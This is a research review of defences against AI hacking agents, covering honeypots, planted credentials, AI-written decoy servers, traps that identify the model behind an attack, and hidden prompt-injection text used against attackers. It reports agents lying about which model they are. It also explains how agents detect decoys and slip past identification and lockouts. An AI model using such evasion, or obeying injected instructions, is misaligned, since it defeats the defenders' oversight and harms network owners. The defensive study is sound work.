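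### What a spending limit does to the attack

An attacker's obvious answer to all these traps is to limit how many tokens its agent can use. Chen and colleagues designed an elaborate system of such limits for businesses. Software outside the model divides the task into fixed subtasks and gives each a single token allowance, so an agent that retries or changes its plan gets no extra tokens. The software also limits the length of tool replies. A subtask that runs out can draw on a small shared reserve, which nobody can refill during the run. In their experiments, this kept total token use within bounds and still let agents finish their normal work.

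Attackers could copy the allowances and length limits fairly easily, but they would struggle to copy the way the system recognises progress. Chen and colleagues' software marks a subtask as finished only after checking the business's own trusted records, such as its order database, and an attacker has no such records for somebody else's network. The harness can record that an agent has used 300,000 tokens, but someone has to try the password the agent brought back to find out whether it is real, and if it is a honeytoken, trying it sets off the alarm.

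A budget also limits the attacker's spending by ending the run. If the agent hasn't found the flaw by then, the trap has worked, at least for now. A generous budget avoids this but lets the traps waste more money. Chen and colleagues describe the same dilemma for retries, where allowing many gives an adversary more to exploit and stopping immediately throws away good work. An agent's success rate with unlimited spending is therefore a poor guide to how it would cope with flooding. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, 2026) proposes taking cost into account when evaluating both attacking and defending agents.

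Restarting the agent from its notes with a larger budget costs only a few more dollars, but it works only if the defender hasn't already found and closed the stolen account.

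## Do honeypots and planted credentials catch attacking agents?

Attacking agents often take bait, so a decoy can make a good alarm. In one large test, they took it about twice as often as people did. A decoy works best where the agent has to look anyway, because an agent that already has a way in may never find it. The alarm doesn't stop the attack unless something responds to it. On the open internet, the best-known honeypot for agents has confirmed only three agents so far.

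### Why touching a decoy is suspicious

Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a fake database or log in with a fake password, so anyone who does is probably an intruder, and alerts from these decoys deserve attention first. Most other alarms have to distinguish hostile activity from similar-looking ordinary work. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never reviewed 67% of them. In some workplaces, up to 99% of alerts are false.

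Scanners contact every address on the open internet, so alerts from a honeypot there are routine, but an alert from one deep inside a company's network is more serious because it means somebody has probably already broken in.

A honeypot can trigger an alert at the first connection, but a fake password triggers one only when someone tries to use it. An agent can therefore read the password, suspect it is fake and move on without triggering an alert.

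Suppose a network has 25 assets, 5 of them decoys, and an intruder touches 5 of the 25 at random. The first is real with probability 20/25, the next with probability 19/24, and so on. The chance of missing every decoy is

20/25 × 19/24 × 18/23 × 17/22 × 16/21 ≈ 0.29

so the intruder hits at least one with probability 71%. An intruder who touches only one asset runs a risk of just 20%. If the intruder searches at random for one particular real asset, the odds are better for the defender. The target and the five decoys are all equally likely to come up first, so the intruder touches a decoy before the target five times out of six.

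Agents choose files based on their names and whatever else they can find out about them, so these details may make a decoy more or less tempting. Tracebit's *Deception vs autonomous AI attackers* warns that a model can sift through large amounts of data and spot a decoy that doesn't match its surroundings, such as one that nobody has accessed for six months.

### Which bait models choose

Kahlhofer and colleagues designed *Honeyquest* (2024), a questionnaire that measures how tempting a decoy is. It shows people snapshots of a computer system, such as a list of files, that mix real weaknesses with traps. The 47 participants (35 professionals and 12 players of hacking competitions) fell for the traps about 37% of the time.

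In *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai gave the same questionnaire to 21 models. The company's white paper *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) reports the results. Each model saw 174 snapshots and marked the lines it would attack and the lines it thought were traps. The models gave 10,962 answers, or three per model for each snapshot. The table shows the share of traps they fell for.

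| Type of snapshot | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of files | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings | 87% | 54% |
| Replies from a web server | 84% | 36% |
| Requests to a web server | 70% | 30% |
| All | 78.5% | 37% |

Every model took more bait than the average person. The rates ranged from 61% for Kimi K2 Thinking to 92% for four models, three of them versions of Claude. Conspicuous bait, such as fake keys and passwords, worked 83 to 100% of the time.

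The models also found more of the real weaknesses than people did (77.6% against 44%). They marked real and fake weaknesses at almost the same rate, which suggests that they marked most things that looked open to attack and were not especially drawn to traps. Marking a line in a questionnaire carries no risk, whereas touching a decoy on a real network may end the attack.

The same problem affects the finding on distraction. Decoys made people about 22% less likely to go for the real weaknesses, but had no significant effect of this kind on the models. The white paper attributes this to agents working in parallel, which lets them pursue both the decoy and the real weakness. But the models had no tools and answered in a single turn, where they could mark both lines, so the test couldn't show them doing anything in parallel.

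Models often attacked traps they seemed to have recognised. When a model voiced suspicion of a trap in its reasoning, it fell for one 73% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick mentioned them in 10% and fell for 68%.

The examples in the white paper make this less strange. Kimi K2.5 identified lines 11 and 12 of one snapshot as decoys, then attacked a trap on line 10 that it had taken for a real weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 did attack something it suspected, a web server advertising a very old version number, because it was "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing". That is reasonable when a wrong guess has no consequences. The 73% probably includes both kinds of case, and it doesn't show how often a model would knowingly set off an alarm.

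*Hacking the Hackers* also concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting bait, but its figures partly contradict this. The share of traps taken fell from 92% to 77% to 73% over three successive versions of Claude Opus, and from 82% to 72% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Horizon3.ai, a security vendor, has a commercial interest in the subject. The blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, considers the study solid but narrow, because it covers only the first stage of an attack and the models had no memory or tools. The study also conflicts with research by Tracebit, in which merely telling agents that decoys might be present sharply reduced their success. Suspicion seems to have changed what agents did in Tracebit's research, but it made little difference in the questionnaire. Nobody has yet established whether the environment, the prompts or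 the decoys explain the discrepancy.

### Bait in a live attack

Tests in which agents carry out a whole attack give a better idea of how often an alarm would sound. Tracebit's *AI agents vs canaries* describes 951 runs by ten frontier models in a simulated company's AWS account. The agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator privileges. In 95.9% of the runs, a canary raised the alarm before the attack succeeded, and the median warning came 8 minutes before the agent's first critical action.

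Tracebit has described attacking agents as "an existential threat" to a company like itself, so it had a strong interest in the outcome. It also designed the test environment, as it did in its later tests. Still, the result shows that frontier models can set off well-placed canaries early and often. In *Context bombs*, Tracebit's co-founder, Cox (2026), called the 8-minute warning a real advantage but "uncomfortably short". A person may need longer than that to read the alert, decide whether it is genuine and find the right account to lock.

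Agents touched traps less often in *AgentLSD* (2026), which added decoy pages and honeytokens to hacking challenges. DeepSeek-V4 touched at least one trap in 57% of the runs that had them, GPT-OSS 120B in 47% and Gemma-4 31B in 39%. One would expect these figures to be higher than the questionnaire's, because a single touch anywhere in a run counted.

The DeepSeek runs also show why detection and protection need to be measured separately. The agent took bait in more than half the runs, which would have set off an alarm. But it solved the challenge in 87% of those runs, compared with 85% of the runs in which it didn't take bait, so without a response to the alarm, the attack would have succeeded about as often.

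At the other extreme, in *Perry* (2025), an agent running the much older Claude 3.7 Sonnet sent about 90% of its commands to decoys, though each defence had only ten trials. The rates in these experiments aren't comparable because the researchers used different numbers of decoys and put them in different places. Placement alone can determine whether almost every agent uses a decoy or no agent sees it.

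### Beside the path or on it

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested decoys on a mock service that stored records. A debugging page leaked the real key needed to export them. The first study left the leak open and put decoys beside it, including a backup file with a fake key and an outdated internal interface. The attacking agent used a model with 9.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

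With both static and adaptive decoys, the agent read the real key, exported the records in six requests and never touched a decoy, although Ghifiardi ran only one session of each. In a third session, without decoys, the agent found the key but kept trying the wrong address for the export until it ran out of time. The 71% in the earlier example doesn't apply here, because an agent that already has a working key doesn't need to search.

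In the second study, Ghifiardi moved the bait to where the leak had been. An agent running an even smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, attacked three versions of the service 20 times each.

| Debugging page | Sessions with records stolen | Sessions with the attacker identified and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Supplies a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

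Ghifiardi paired the sessions, giving both agents in each pair the same task and random seed. In all 20 pairs, the agent facing the leaking page succeeded and the one facing the planted key failed. If the defence made no difference, the chance of 20 such differences all being in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about 1 in 500,000.

Removing the leak was enough to prevent every theft. The planted key let the service identify the attacker and lock it out for 15 minutes. This failed in one session, where the agent read the page but tried a credential that the service didn't recognise, and ran out of turns.

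The planted key couldn't have prevented any further thefts, because Ghifiardi had closed the service's only weakness. A real network usually has other weaknesses that its owner doesn't know about, and locking an intruder out after it uses a planted key might stop it from reaching them. The experiment doesn't test that, but it does show that a defender who knows about a leak should close it first and then consider putting a honeytoken in its place.

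Ghifiardi told the agent which pages to look at and where to export the records, so the 19 out of 20 result measures whether an agent uses a planted key it has found, not whether it finds one. A larger model might check the key more carefully before using it. With only 20 sessions, the 0 out of 20 result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

The third study measured how quickly an alarm can lead to a lockout. Ghifiardi set up the service on Google Cloud with OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot, and gave the attacking client a valid access token. The client logged in to the honeypot, and the service refused its next export no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began. After the lockout, a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The test didn't use a language model, and the 303 milliseconds comes from a single measurement, but the result suggests that an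 8-minute warning is plenty of time if the response is automatic.

An automatic lockout blocks only one client, so an attacker working from several machines can continue from the others. It can also block the wrong client, as happened in a later trial when a legitimate AI agent used the planted key.

### How many agents has a public honeypot caught?

A honeypot on the open internet can help measure how many attackers are agents, if its operators can distinguish them from scripts and people. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe one they built for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. It imitates a poorly protected SSH server. Its welcome message, some of its files and the output of common commands contain instructions for a language model to do something unusual.

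The post *Hunting for AI Hackers*, by one of the researchers, gives the example of a hint that the password is the name of the first US president. An ordinary script can't understand the hint, and a person needs several seconds to read it and type an answer, whereas test agents running GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds. A visitor that follows such text counts as a potential agent, and as a confirmed one if it also replies quickly. Speed alone doesn't identify an agent, because most scripts are just as fast.

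Reworr and Volkov's honeypot had recorded 8,130,731 interactions and 8 potential agents by January 2025. By December 2025, the totals had reached 16.6 million interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones, according to Palisade Research's public dashboard, *LLM Agent Honeypot*. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report over 21 million connection attempts by early 2026 but still only 14 potential and 3 confirmed agents, or about one confirmed agent for every 7 million attempts.

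Some of the 14 detections may not have been agents. Reworr and Volkov describe a visitor that followed the hidden text but often paused for more than 10 seconds between commands, and they think it was probably a person. The detections also came from only seven internet addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate attackers.

The count could also be much too low, for several reasons:

- Attempts aren't attackers. One address alone made over 156,000 of them, so a few busy scripts can make agents look rarer than they are.
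- Agents often leave scanning and password guessing to ordinary programs, in which case the model may never read the hidden text.
- Reworr and Volkov set the time limit using GPT-4o. A newer model that reasons at length before each command could easily miss it, and an attacker can add a delay on purpose, though that slows down an attack on many targets.
- The honeypot started with 10 addresses and covers only SSH. Groups that choose their victims, as the operators of GTG-1002 did, have little reason to visit it.

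The hidden text has also become less reliable. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) used text of the same style to ask agents running five newer models which model they were. None revealed its model in 30 runs. All the agents whose reasoning the researchers analysed identified the text as a prompt injection, and more than half called the server a honeypot or trap because of it. The agents still sent something to the requested address 27 times, so the text can expose an agent without fooling it.

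An attacker can also prepare an agent to recognize honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite a penetration-testing agent called Rouxii, which identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt described the clues to look for, and in 19% when it didn't. Inside a company network, the agent may recognize a honeypot too late to avoid detection, because it has to contact the honeypot to examine it. Research honeypots are affected more when agents recognize them and leave, because they need visitors to stay and read.

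The latest Palisade count also predates ARTEX, so it is best read as a minimum for one kind of target before that framework spread.

### Identifying the model and the harness

Pasquini and colleagues make the agent supply information to get something it wants, instead of hiding an instruction for it. They call a service that does this a shibboleth trap, after the biblical word whose pronunciation revealed where a speaker came from. The trap is meant to identify the model and harness behind an attack, using only what reaches the defender's server.

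One trap imitates a server that hands out deployment keys. To connect, the client has to name the model it runs on, as if this were an ordinary part of the protocol. It then has to write several short work documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it receives the keys. Agents gave their true model name in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the question as hostile during the attack.

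The researchers identify the model in two steps:

1. They take the first plausible name the agent gives, ignoring placeholders and retired models that agents often name instead of themselves. This filter matters, because 32% of runs included at least one false name. An agent running Grok 4.6 made 123 attempts to connect under 41 different names, not counting variant spellings, and gave its true one only once.
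2. If there is no plausible name, they analyse the writing. A program breaks it into fragments of two to five characters, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and compares the result with samples from known models. The closest match wins.

The two steps together identified the right model out of 15 candidates in 90 to 92% of runs, compared with about 7% for random guessing. Accuracy barely changed when the samples didn't include the agent's harness or task.

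Most of this accuracy comes from agents giving their names. Names alone identified the right model in 88 to 90% of runs on the same two traps, and writing alone did so in about half. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the first step fell from 95% to 8%. The writing still identified the right model in 77% of the runs with a false name. The defender can recover much of the loss by accepting a name only if it belongs to a model whose writing is already on file. This raised the accuracy for lying agents to 79%.

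Identifying the harness requires a different trap, because the harness has little influence on what the model writes. Some harnesses hide part of any password they find in a server's reply before the model sees it. The trap therefore leaks a password, and if the agent tries to log in with a shortened version, the way it was shortened points to a particular harness. The trap also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records what happens. Some harnesses give up sooner than others, so the timeout that gets an agent out of a tarpit can also help identify its harness. These and similar clues identified the right harness out of four in 92% of runs.

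This could help a defender choose traps, because the same traps affected models and harnesses very differently in Tracebit's tests. It is much less useful for identifying who is behind an attack. Many ARTEX users run models from the same DeepSeek family, so unrelated groups could leave the same fingerprint.

Pasquini and colleagues have begun a small deployment on real systems, which has already recorded some attacks. In one, the trap identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the laboratory tests. An agent that names its model can reveal one the defender has never seen, whereas analysing the agent's writing can only pick from models already on file.

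## Can decoys keep an agent away from the real target?

Decoys have kept agents away from the real target in experiments, though the results vary a lot. One system of decoys cut the number of successful attacks from 29 out of 60 to zero, while another lowered the success rate only from 96% to 79%. In both cases the real application stayed open, so it was safe only while the agent went after the decoys. A defender can instead wait until a visitor behaves like an attacker and then send all its requests to an isolated copy of the application, where even a working exploit does no harm. This has also worked well, but the defender must be able to tell visitors apart, and no one has yet compared it with simply blocking the attacker.

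### How AgentSnare invents a server

Wang and colleagues built AgentSnare after finding that lures planted in advance barely distracted current agents. Their decoy grows as the agent explores it:

1. A small program in front of the web application adds pointers to a maintenance login that needs no password. It puts them where penetration testers routinely look, such as comments in the page's code. It passes requests on to the real application unchanged, so the real flaw stays within reach.
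2. An agent that logs in sees what looks like the command line of the application's server. When it asks for something that doesn't exist yet, such as a configuration file, a language model with 4 billion parameters writes one to fit what the agent has done so far. The model also lists the facts that the file implies, for instance that there is a database at a certain address.
3. Ordinary software checks the proposal against a record of everything the fake server has already revealed. It rejects contradictions, real secrets and leads that have nothing to do with the request. A configuration file may contain a password, for example, but not an unrelated way to gain administrator rights. If the proposal fails, the agent gets an error message.
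4. Accepted facts go into the record. If the agent reopens the file, edits it or queries the fake database, the software answers from the record without calling the model.

Wang and colleagues trained the small model to write decoys that keep an agent exploring. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote three versions of each decoy, and a separate copy of it played the attacker and responded to each version four times. The version that most often kept the attacker exploring became a training example. The final set had 24,807 examples, none of them from CVE-Bench.

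If the decoy works, the agent eventually finds something on the fake server that looks like proof of a break-in and submits it as evidence that it has finished the job.

### What AgentSnare achieved

Three measures track how far the decoy controls an attack:

- Delay is the share of all the agent's tool calls that go to the decoy.
- Divert is the same share, counted only after the agent first touches the decoy.
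- Defuse is the share of the agent's claims of success that rest on evidence from the decoy.

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, 49 of them to the decoy, starting with call 20. Delay is 49%. Divert is 60%, because 48 of the 80 calls after call 20 go to the decoy.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare on 15 applications drawn at random from CVE-Bench. Four models attacked each application three times, with up to 200 tool calls per run. On average, Delay was 49.9%, Divert was 57.2% and Defuse was 89.5% (648 of 724 claims).

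The experiment compared AgentSnare with two other honeypots behind the same maintenance login. Cowrie, an open-source program, imitates a command line with scripted replies, while HoneyLLMd uses GPT-5.4-mini to write its replies. The table shows how many of the 15 applications each model actually compromised in at least one of its three runs.

| Attacking model | No defence | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare |
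|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| All four (out of 60) | 29 | 19 | 13 | 0 |

Two of the models account for 24 of the 29 undefended compromises, so the experiment provides little evidence about the other two. MiniMax's extra success against HoneyLLMd is probably chance. None of the 29 pairs that were vulnerable without a defence was compromised with the lures in place, but the true rate could still be up to about 12%. Even so, this is the strongest published result for lures alone, because the real flaw was open the whole time and each model had three attempts at it.

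Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using another attacking model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash. It compromised 6 of the 15 applications without a defence, none with the full system, and 3 when the small model hadn't had the special training. When they replaced the small model with GPT-6 Luna, a stronger general-purpose model, the attacker compromised 1 application if Luna used the record of facts and 4 if Luna improvised without it. This suggests that keeping the deception consistent matters more than using a stronger model, but with 15 applications even the difference between 0 and 4 could be chance.

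### Lures that did less

AgentTrap, by Wang, Yu and Sun, puts a fake page beside a real one. The real page has an SQL injection flaw, which lets a visitor insert database commands into an ordinary request. A language model writes the fake page's replies and makes them look more promising the longer the agent persists. With the fake page in place, successful attacks fell only from 46 of 48 runs (95.8%) to 38 of 48 (79.2%).

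Most of that drop comes from two of the 16 combinations of agent and model, both using DeepSeek V4 Flash. They went from five successes in six runs to none, and in all six runs with the fake page they sent it the secret keys to their own model accounts. The other 14 combinations went from 41 successes in 42 runs to 38, so the fake page made little or no difference to most agents.

AgentTrap's target was easier than most of CVE-Bench, and an agent that quickly finds the real flaw has little reason to pursue a fake one. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 also found most of the CVE-Bench applications easy until AgentSnare protected them. The type of goal may matter too. AgentTrap's agents needed one particular secret, whereas CVE-Bench accepts any of eight kinds of damage, so a decoy has more ways to fake success.

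*Perry* tested decoys across a simulated company network. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in 0 of 10 with each of three decoy arrangements. Ten runs per arrangement are too few to conclude much. An agent with a 20% chance of success in each run would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Even with the three arrangements pooled, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

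*Perry* has firmer results for scripted attackers because it tested them in many more scenarios. Passive decoys slowed these attackers but seldom stopped them, because the scripts were fast enough to try every path. The defences that stopped them reacted to the attack, for example by restoring to a clean state any machine that had touched a decoy.

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) measured how long a honeypot can hold an agent. They had language models imitate 16 web services, and gave each attacking agent a goal such as changing an administrator's password. The agents could leave if the goal seemed out of reach or they suspected a honeypot. On average, the agents sent 78.5 requests to the honeypots run by language models and 30.7 to simpler ones that followed fixed rules. They also recognised the fixed-rule honeypots far more often.

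In a further test, Vero and colleagues told the honeypots to convince agents that the service couldn't be hacked. The agents stayed for 101.9 requests on average rather than giving up sooner, and they identified the service as a honeypot in 45% of runs, up from 24%.

These figures measure how much the agents engaged with the decoys, but not whether the decoys diverted them from a real target, because there was none. An agent that sends 80 requests to a fake service when it has nothing else to attack might send far fewer if a real flaw were nearby.

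### Moving the attacker to a copy

Defenders can also route an agent to a decoy, which works even if the agent wouldn't choose the decoy itself. This idea predates language models. The shadow honeypot, a 2005 design, relied on a detector to spot unusual traffic, which it sent to a closely monitored copy of the service. The honey-patch, a 2014 design, sent attackers who tried an already fixed flaw to a decoy copy where the attack seemed to work, but it covered only flaws the owner knew about.

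Roh and colleagues replaced both requirements with a plan made by a language model from the application's source code. Before any attack, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent, which isn't told what the real flaw is, reads the code and settings, probes a test copy, and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. Another agent uses the list to design decoy pages, fake endpoints (addresses that programs can send requests to), honeytokens and detection rules. Automatic checks then confirm, among other things, that no decoy uses an address from the real application.

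During an attack, a router follows the plan without calling a language model. It treats a visitor as a suspect after a request that contains a recognisable attack pattern, or after five requests in twenty for pages that don't exist. Suspects still reach the real application. The router confirms a visitor as an attacker if the visitor does any of the following:

- uses a honeytoken
- opens a decoy page or a fake endpoint
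- sends an attack pattern to one of the places on the list.

The confirming request and every later one go to the copy, which has its own network and storage and a fake secret. The copy has the same flaw as the original, so a genuine exploit will work on it.

Roh and colleagues tested this against Claude Opus 4.8 and against ARTEX running DeepSeek V4 Flash, with one run per task. The table shows the results for static deception.

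| Attacker and tasks | Real compromise, no defence | Real compromise, with the defence | Exploit worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The last row is the fairest test because the new tasks played no part in the design of the defence. Roh and colleagues developed it on the CVE-Bench tasks, using observations of Opus 4.8 attacking them. In the middle row, only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid, mainly because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool in seven of the others, though it compromised nothing in those seven either. Across both sets of tasks, ARTEX beat 30 applications without the defence that also had a valid defended run. It beat none of those 30 with the defence in place, which is compatible with a true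 success rate of up to 11.6%.

The last column shows that the defence diverted many of the attacks to the copy without stopping them. On the new tasks, ARTEX's exploits worked about as often with the defence (12 of 20, all on the copy) as without it (15 of 20). With one run per task, Roh and colleagues can't rule out that the decoys also made the exploits somewhat less likely to work.

Adaptive deception added little. The adaptive version, which also had stricter router rules, let through one of Opus 4.8's 40 attacks, while the non-adaptive version let through five, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither version let through any of ARTEX's attacks. The extra decoys could hardly have protected the real application, because they appeared only after the router had moved the attacker to the copy.

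The decoys might still have misled whoever was running the attack. Across both versions, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in 20 of those it had no working exploit. In one report it correctly called an administrator's password a decoy because the login had failed, then listed a planted key from the same file as genuine.

Opus 4.8, by contrast, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. This result isn't directly comparable with the AgentSnare test, where 92% of Opus 4.6's claims rested on decoy evidence, because Roh and colleagues counted only planted secrets. They also told the agent in its brief to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts and to note any decoys it saw.

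### Would blocking work just as well?

The router usually confirmed ARTEX after five or six requests, within about 20 to 27 seconds. In 28 of the 51 valid runs with static deception, it did so because the agent sent an attack pattern to a place on the list, before taking any bait.

A router that returned an error at that moment would also have kept those requests away from the real application. Roh and colleagues didn't test this, as they compared their defence only with no defence. They acknowledge they can't say how much the lures add to a detector set up by a language model or to an ordinary web firewall.

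Routing could have other advantages over blocking. Blocking clearly shows an agent that it has been noticed, and it may look for another way in. On the new tasks, ARTEX typically kept attacking for almost 25 minutes after the router had confirmed it, which was nearly all the time it had. This gives the defender time to respond and watch the exploit work. But the defender also has to keep the copy running and isolated, which blocking doesn't require.

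Both approaches fail if the first attack succeeds before the router has confirmed that the visitor is an attacker. The planning agent's list included the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 CVE-Bench plans. When the list left it out, the defence relied on the attacker trying something else first. ARTEX always did, but an attacker that went straight to the unlisted flaw with a working exploit would get through. In two runs, a few attack patterns reached the real application before confirmation, though none worked.

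The experiment also gave the attacker its own entrance, so the router could correctly identify every request the attacker made. A real site would have to go by the visitor's address or login session, and an attacker who changed either would start again as a new visitor. That wouldn't help the attacker at the places on the list, because the router diverts the first request that contains a recognisable attack pattern, but it would allow more attempts at the places the list had missed.

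The same problem arises when several agents attack. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, there were five attacking agents with separate identities. Three of them used a planted key, and the service cut each one off within a minute of supplying it. The other two kept their access. None of the five stole any records, but they were all trying an address that didn't exist, so this isn't evidence that the defence worked.

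### Why did the questionnaire find no diversion?

When models answered the Honeyquest questionnaire, decoys didn't make them significantly less likely to pick the real weaknesses. *Hacking the Hackers* takes this as a reason not to rely on misdirection. AgentSnare's results seem to contradict this, but a questionnaire only measures what looks worth attacking. The outcome of a live attack also depends on when the agent stops, what resources it has, where the decoys are and whether they still seem real on closer inspection.

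An agent that takes the bait can reach the real target only if it keeps going. In Tracebit's test, the fake report protected real targets because some agents believed it and stopped. AgentSnare's agents claimed success about four times per run, so a false claim didn't always end the attack. Wang and colleagues applied the same stopping rule to every defence but don't describe it, so it's hard to tell how many attacks ended because the agent thought it had won. An attacker could weaken this protection by having the harness check each claim of success and make the agent continue if the claim is false.

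Each call an agent makes to a decoy uses up part of its call budget. If an agent has 200 calls and uses half of them on decoys, any attack that needs more than 100 calls will fail, even if the agent never stops looking for the real flaw. Testing undefended agents with a limit of 100 calls would have shown how much of AgentSnare's effect comes from lost calls alone, but Wang and colleagues didn't do this.

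The best evidence that budgets matter comes from a different task, searching source code for flaws. In *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent took about 11 times as long to check a suspected flaw as to propose it. In a typical run, the agent suspected 32 flaws, began checking 24, and abandoned most of those checks. A defender who adds convincing fake flaws can therefore use up a lot of the agent's effort.

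Their decoys are pieces of code that look dangerous but can never do harm. In one type, the dangerous line runs only if someone supplies a number x for which

x² ≡ A (mod N)

meaning that x² and A leave the same remainder when divided by N. N is the product of two secret prime numbers, and the defender chooses A so that no such x exists. Anyone who knows the primes can confirm this quickly, but an agent that sees only A and N faces a very hard problem.

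With the same budget, five models found 38.7 to 60.4% fewer real flaws in code that contained these decoys than in code without them. They spent 30.6 to 51.5% of their output tokens checking the decoys. When Zhang and colleagues warned an agent about possible decoys, it still found 37.2% fewer flaws than an agent given the same warning but no decoys. With a larger budget, the models would presumably find some of the flaws they missed, and an agent attacking a live website can often test an idea with less work.

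A decoy can hinder an agent only if it is placed where the agent will try it before getting what it needs. Ghifiardi's agent ignored the decoys beside its path because it had already found a working key. In *Perry*, one mix of decoys delayed a scripted copy of the 2017 attack on the credit agency Equifax by 49%. The same mix caused a delay of only about 2.5% for an attacker that already knew the network, because that attacker touched decoys only after it had stolen all the data. AgentSnare advertises its fake login in nearly every reply from the website, so an agent is very likely to see it. But being easy to find isn't enough, since Cowrie had exactly the same placement and attackers still compromised the real application in 19 of the 60 pairings of model and application.

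Cowrie lacks depth. An agent can open the file, try the password and compare the answers, which a model answering a questionnaire can't do. The agents in *Honeyval* often cited slow responses and contradictions between replies as reasons for suspecting a honeypot. To save tokens, Vero and colleagues tried leaving out the earlier conversation whenever a reply didn't seem to need it. One agent then recognised the honeypot in 66% of runs instead of 38%, although the replies had also become slower.

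Checking therefore helps the agent against a shallow decoy, which it can dismiss after a call or two. Against a consistent decoy, each check uses another call and seems to confirm that the server is real. This may be why AgentSnare also let through no attacks by the honeypot-hunting agent from *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), which looked for signs of a decoy throughout.

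## Do hidden instructions stop an attacking agent, and is striking back lawful?

In 2024, hidden instructions stopped nearly every attack in the first experiments, but newer models often recognise them. In 2026, short texts that trigger a model's safety refusal stopped several leading models, though they may not work on a model without safety training. Other traps reach the attacker's machine, where they steal the agent's access key or run the defender's code. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a private company that breaks into an attacker's computer this way is probably committing a crime.

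### Why a reply can act as an instruction

A language model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens. The harness labels which parts came from the operator and which from the target, and developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions. But the labels are also text, and training has taught the model to follow instructions, so it may follow one in a web page instead of the operator's.

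Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because whoever writes the instruction never talks to the model directly. It usually threatens ordinary users, for instance when an assistant reads a malicious email. A defender can also use it against an attacking agent, because the agent can't disregard everything that sounds like an instruction. If it ignored an error message with instructions to log in first, it would miss information about how the site works.

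### Mantis

Mantis, the system with the endless file tree, relies on such instructions. Pasquini and colleagues gave it two main decoys, a file server that lets anyone log in and a login page with an SQL injection flaw. Mantis adds the hidden text to its reply only after a visitor has exploited a decoy, so the visitor is unlikely to be an ordinary user. A person viewing the reply in a browser or terminal doesn't see the text, but an agent reading the raw reply does.

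Agents were easier to steer once they had made some progress. Text that seemed to help with the attack also worked better than text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions.

The easy practice machines, from the training site Hack The Box, made the test harder for Mantis because an agent could break in quickly. Pasquini and colleagues also tried two harder machines, but the agent failed all five attempts on each even without Mantis defending it, so these tests couldn't show whether Mantis offered any protection.

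The agents broke into the easy machines in 134 of 150 runs without Mantis and in less than 3% of runs with it. Mantis trapped the agent or took over its machine in about 95% of runs. Most of Mantis's failures involved the login page, where agents often failed in their first attempt to exploit the flaw and moved on to another service before seeing the hidden text.

Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the shibboleth experiments, agents running newer models recognised similar text as a prompt injection.

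### Misleading an agent without instructions

A defender can also plant false information and let the agent draw its own conclusions. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, which Ayzenshteyn and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, describes 15 techniques, most of which need no injected instruction. They serve three purposes:

- Cloaks make valuable files or services look unimportant, so that the agent passes over them.
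- Honey exposes the agent. One kind of honeytoken contains characters that people and language models copy differently, so the copy shows which of them read it.
- Traps stop the agent or hold it up, for example with false logs that persuade it to give up.

The techniques exploit seven weaknesses of language models, including a preference for textbook examples and a tendency to follow one lead until it is exhausted. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues observed that tendency in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all now outdated. Some rare tokens also made certain models hallucinate.

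The techniques protected all 11 practice machines in the tests. *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, an October 2024 preprint on the same approach, reported success rates of "up to 90%", which is the best result, not the average. The 2025 study assumed that no person would rescue a stuck agent during a run. That assumption fits a cheap attack on thousands of targets better than an espionage campaign, where an operator may check on the agent every few hours.

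False information may remain useful for longer than hidden instructions. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in a web page, and attackers can prompt their agents to do the same. But an agent that ignored all the information on the page couldn't attack anything. Fixed lures have become less effective as models have improved, so the false information still has to hold up when an agent checks it.

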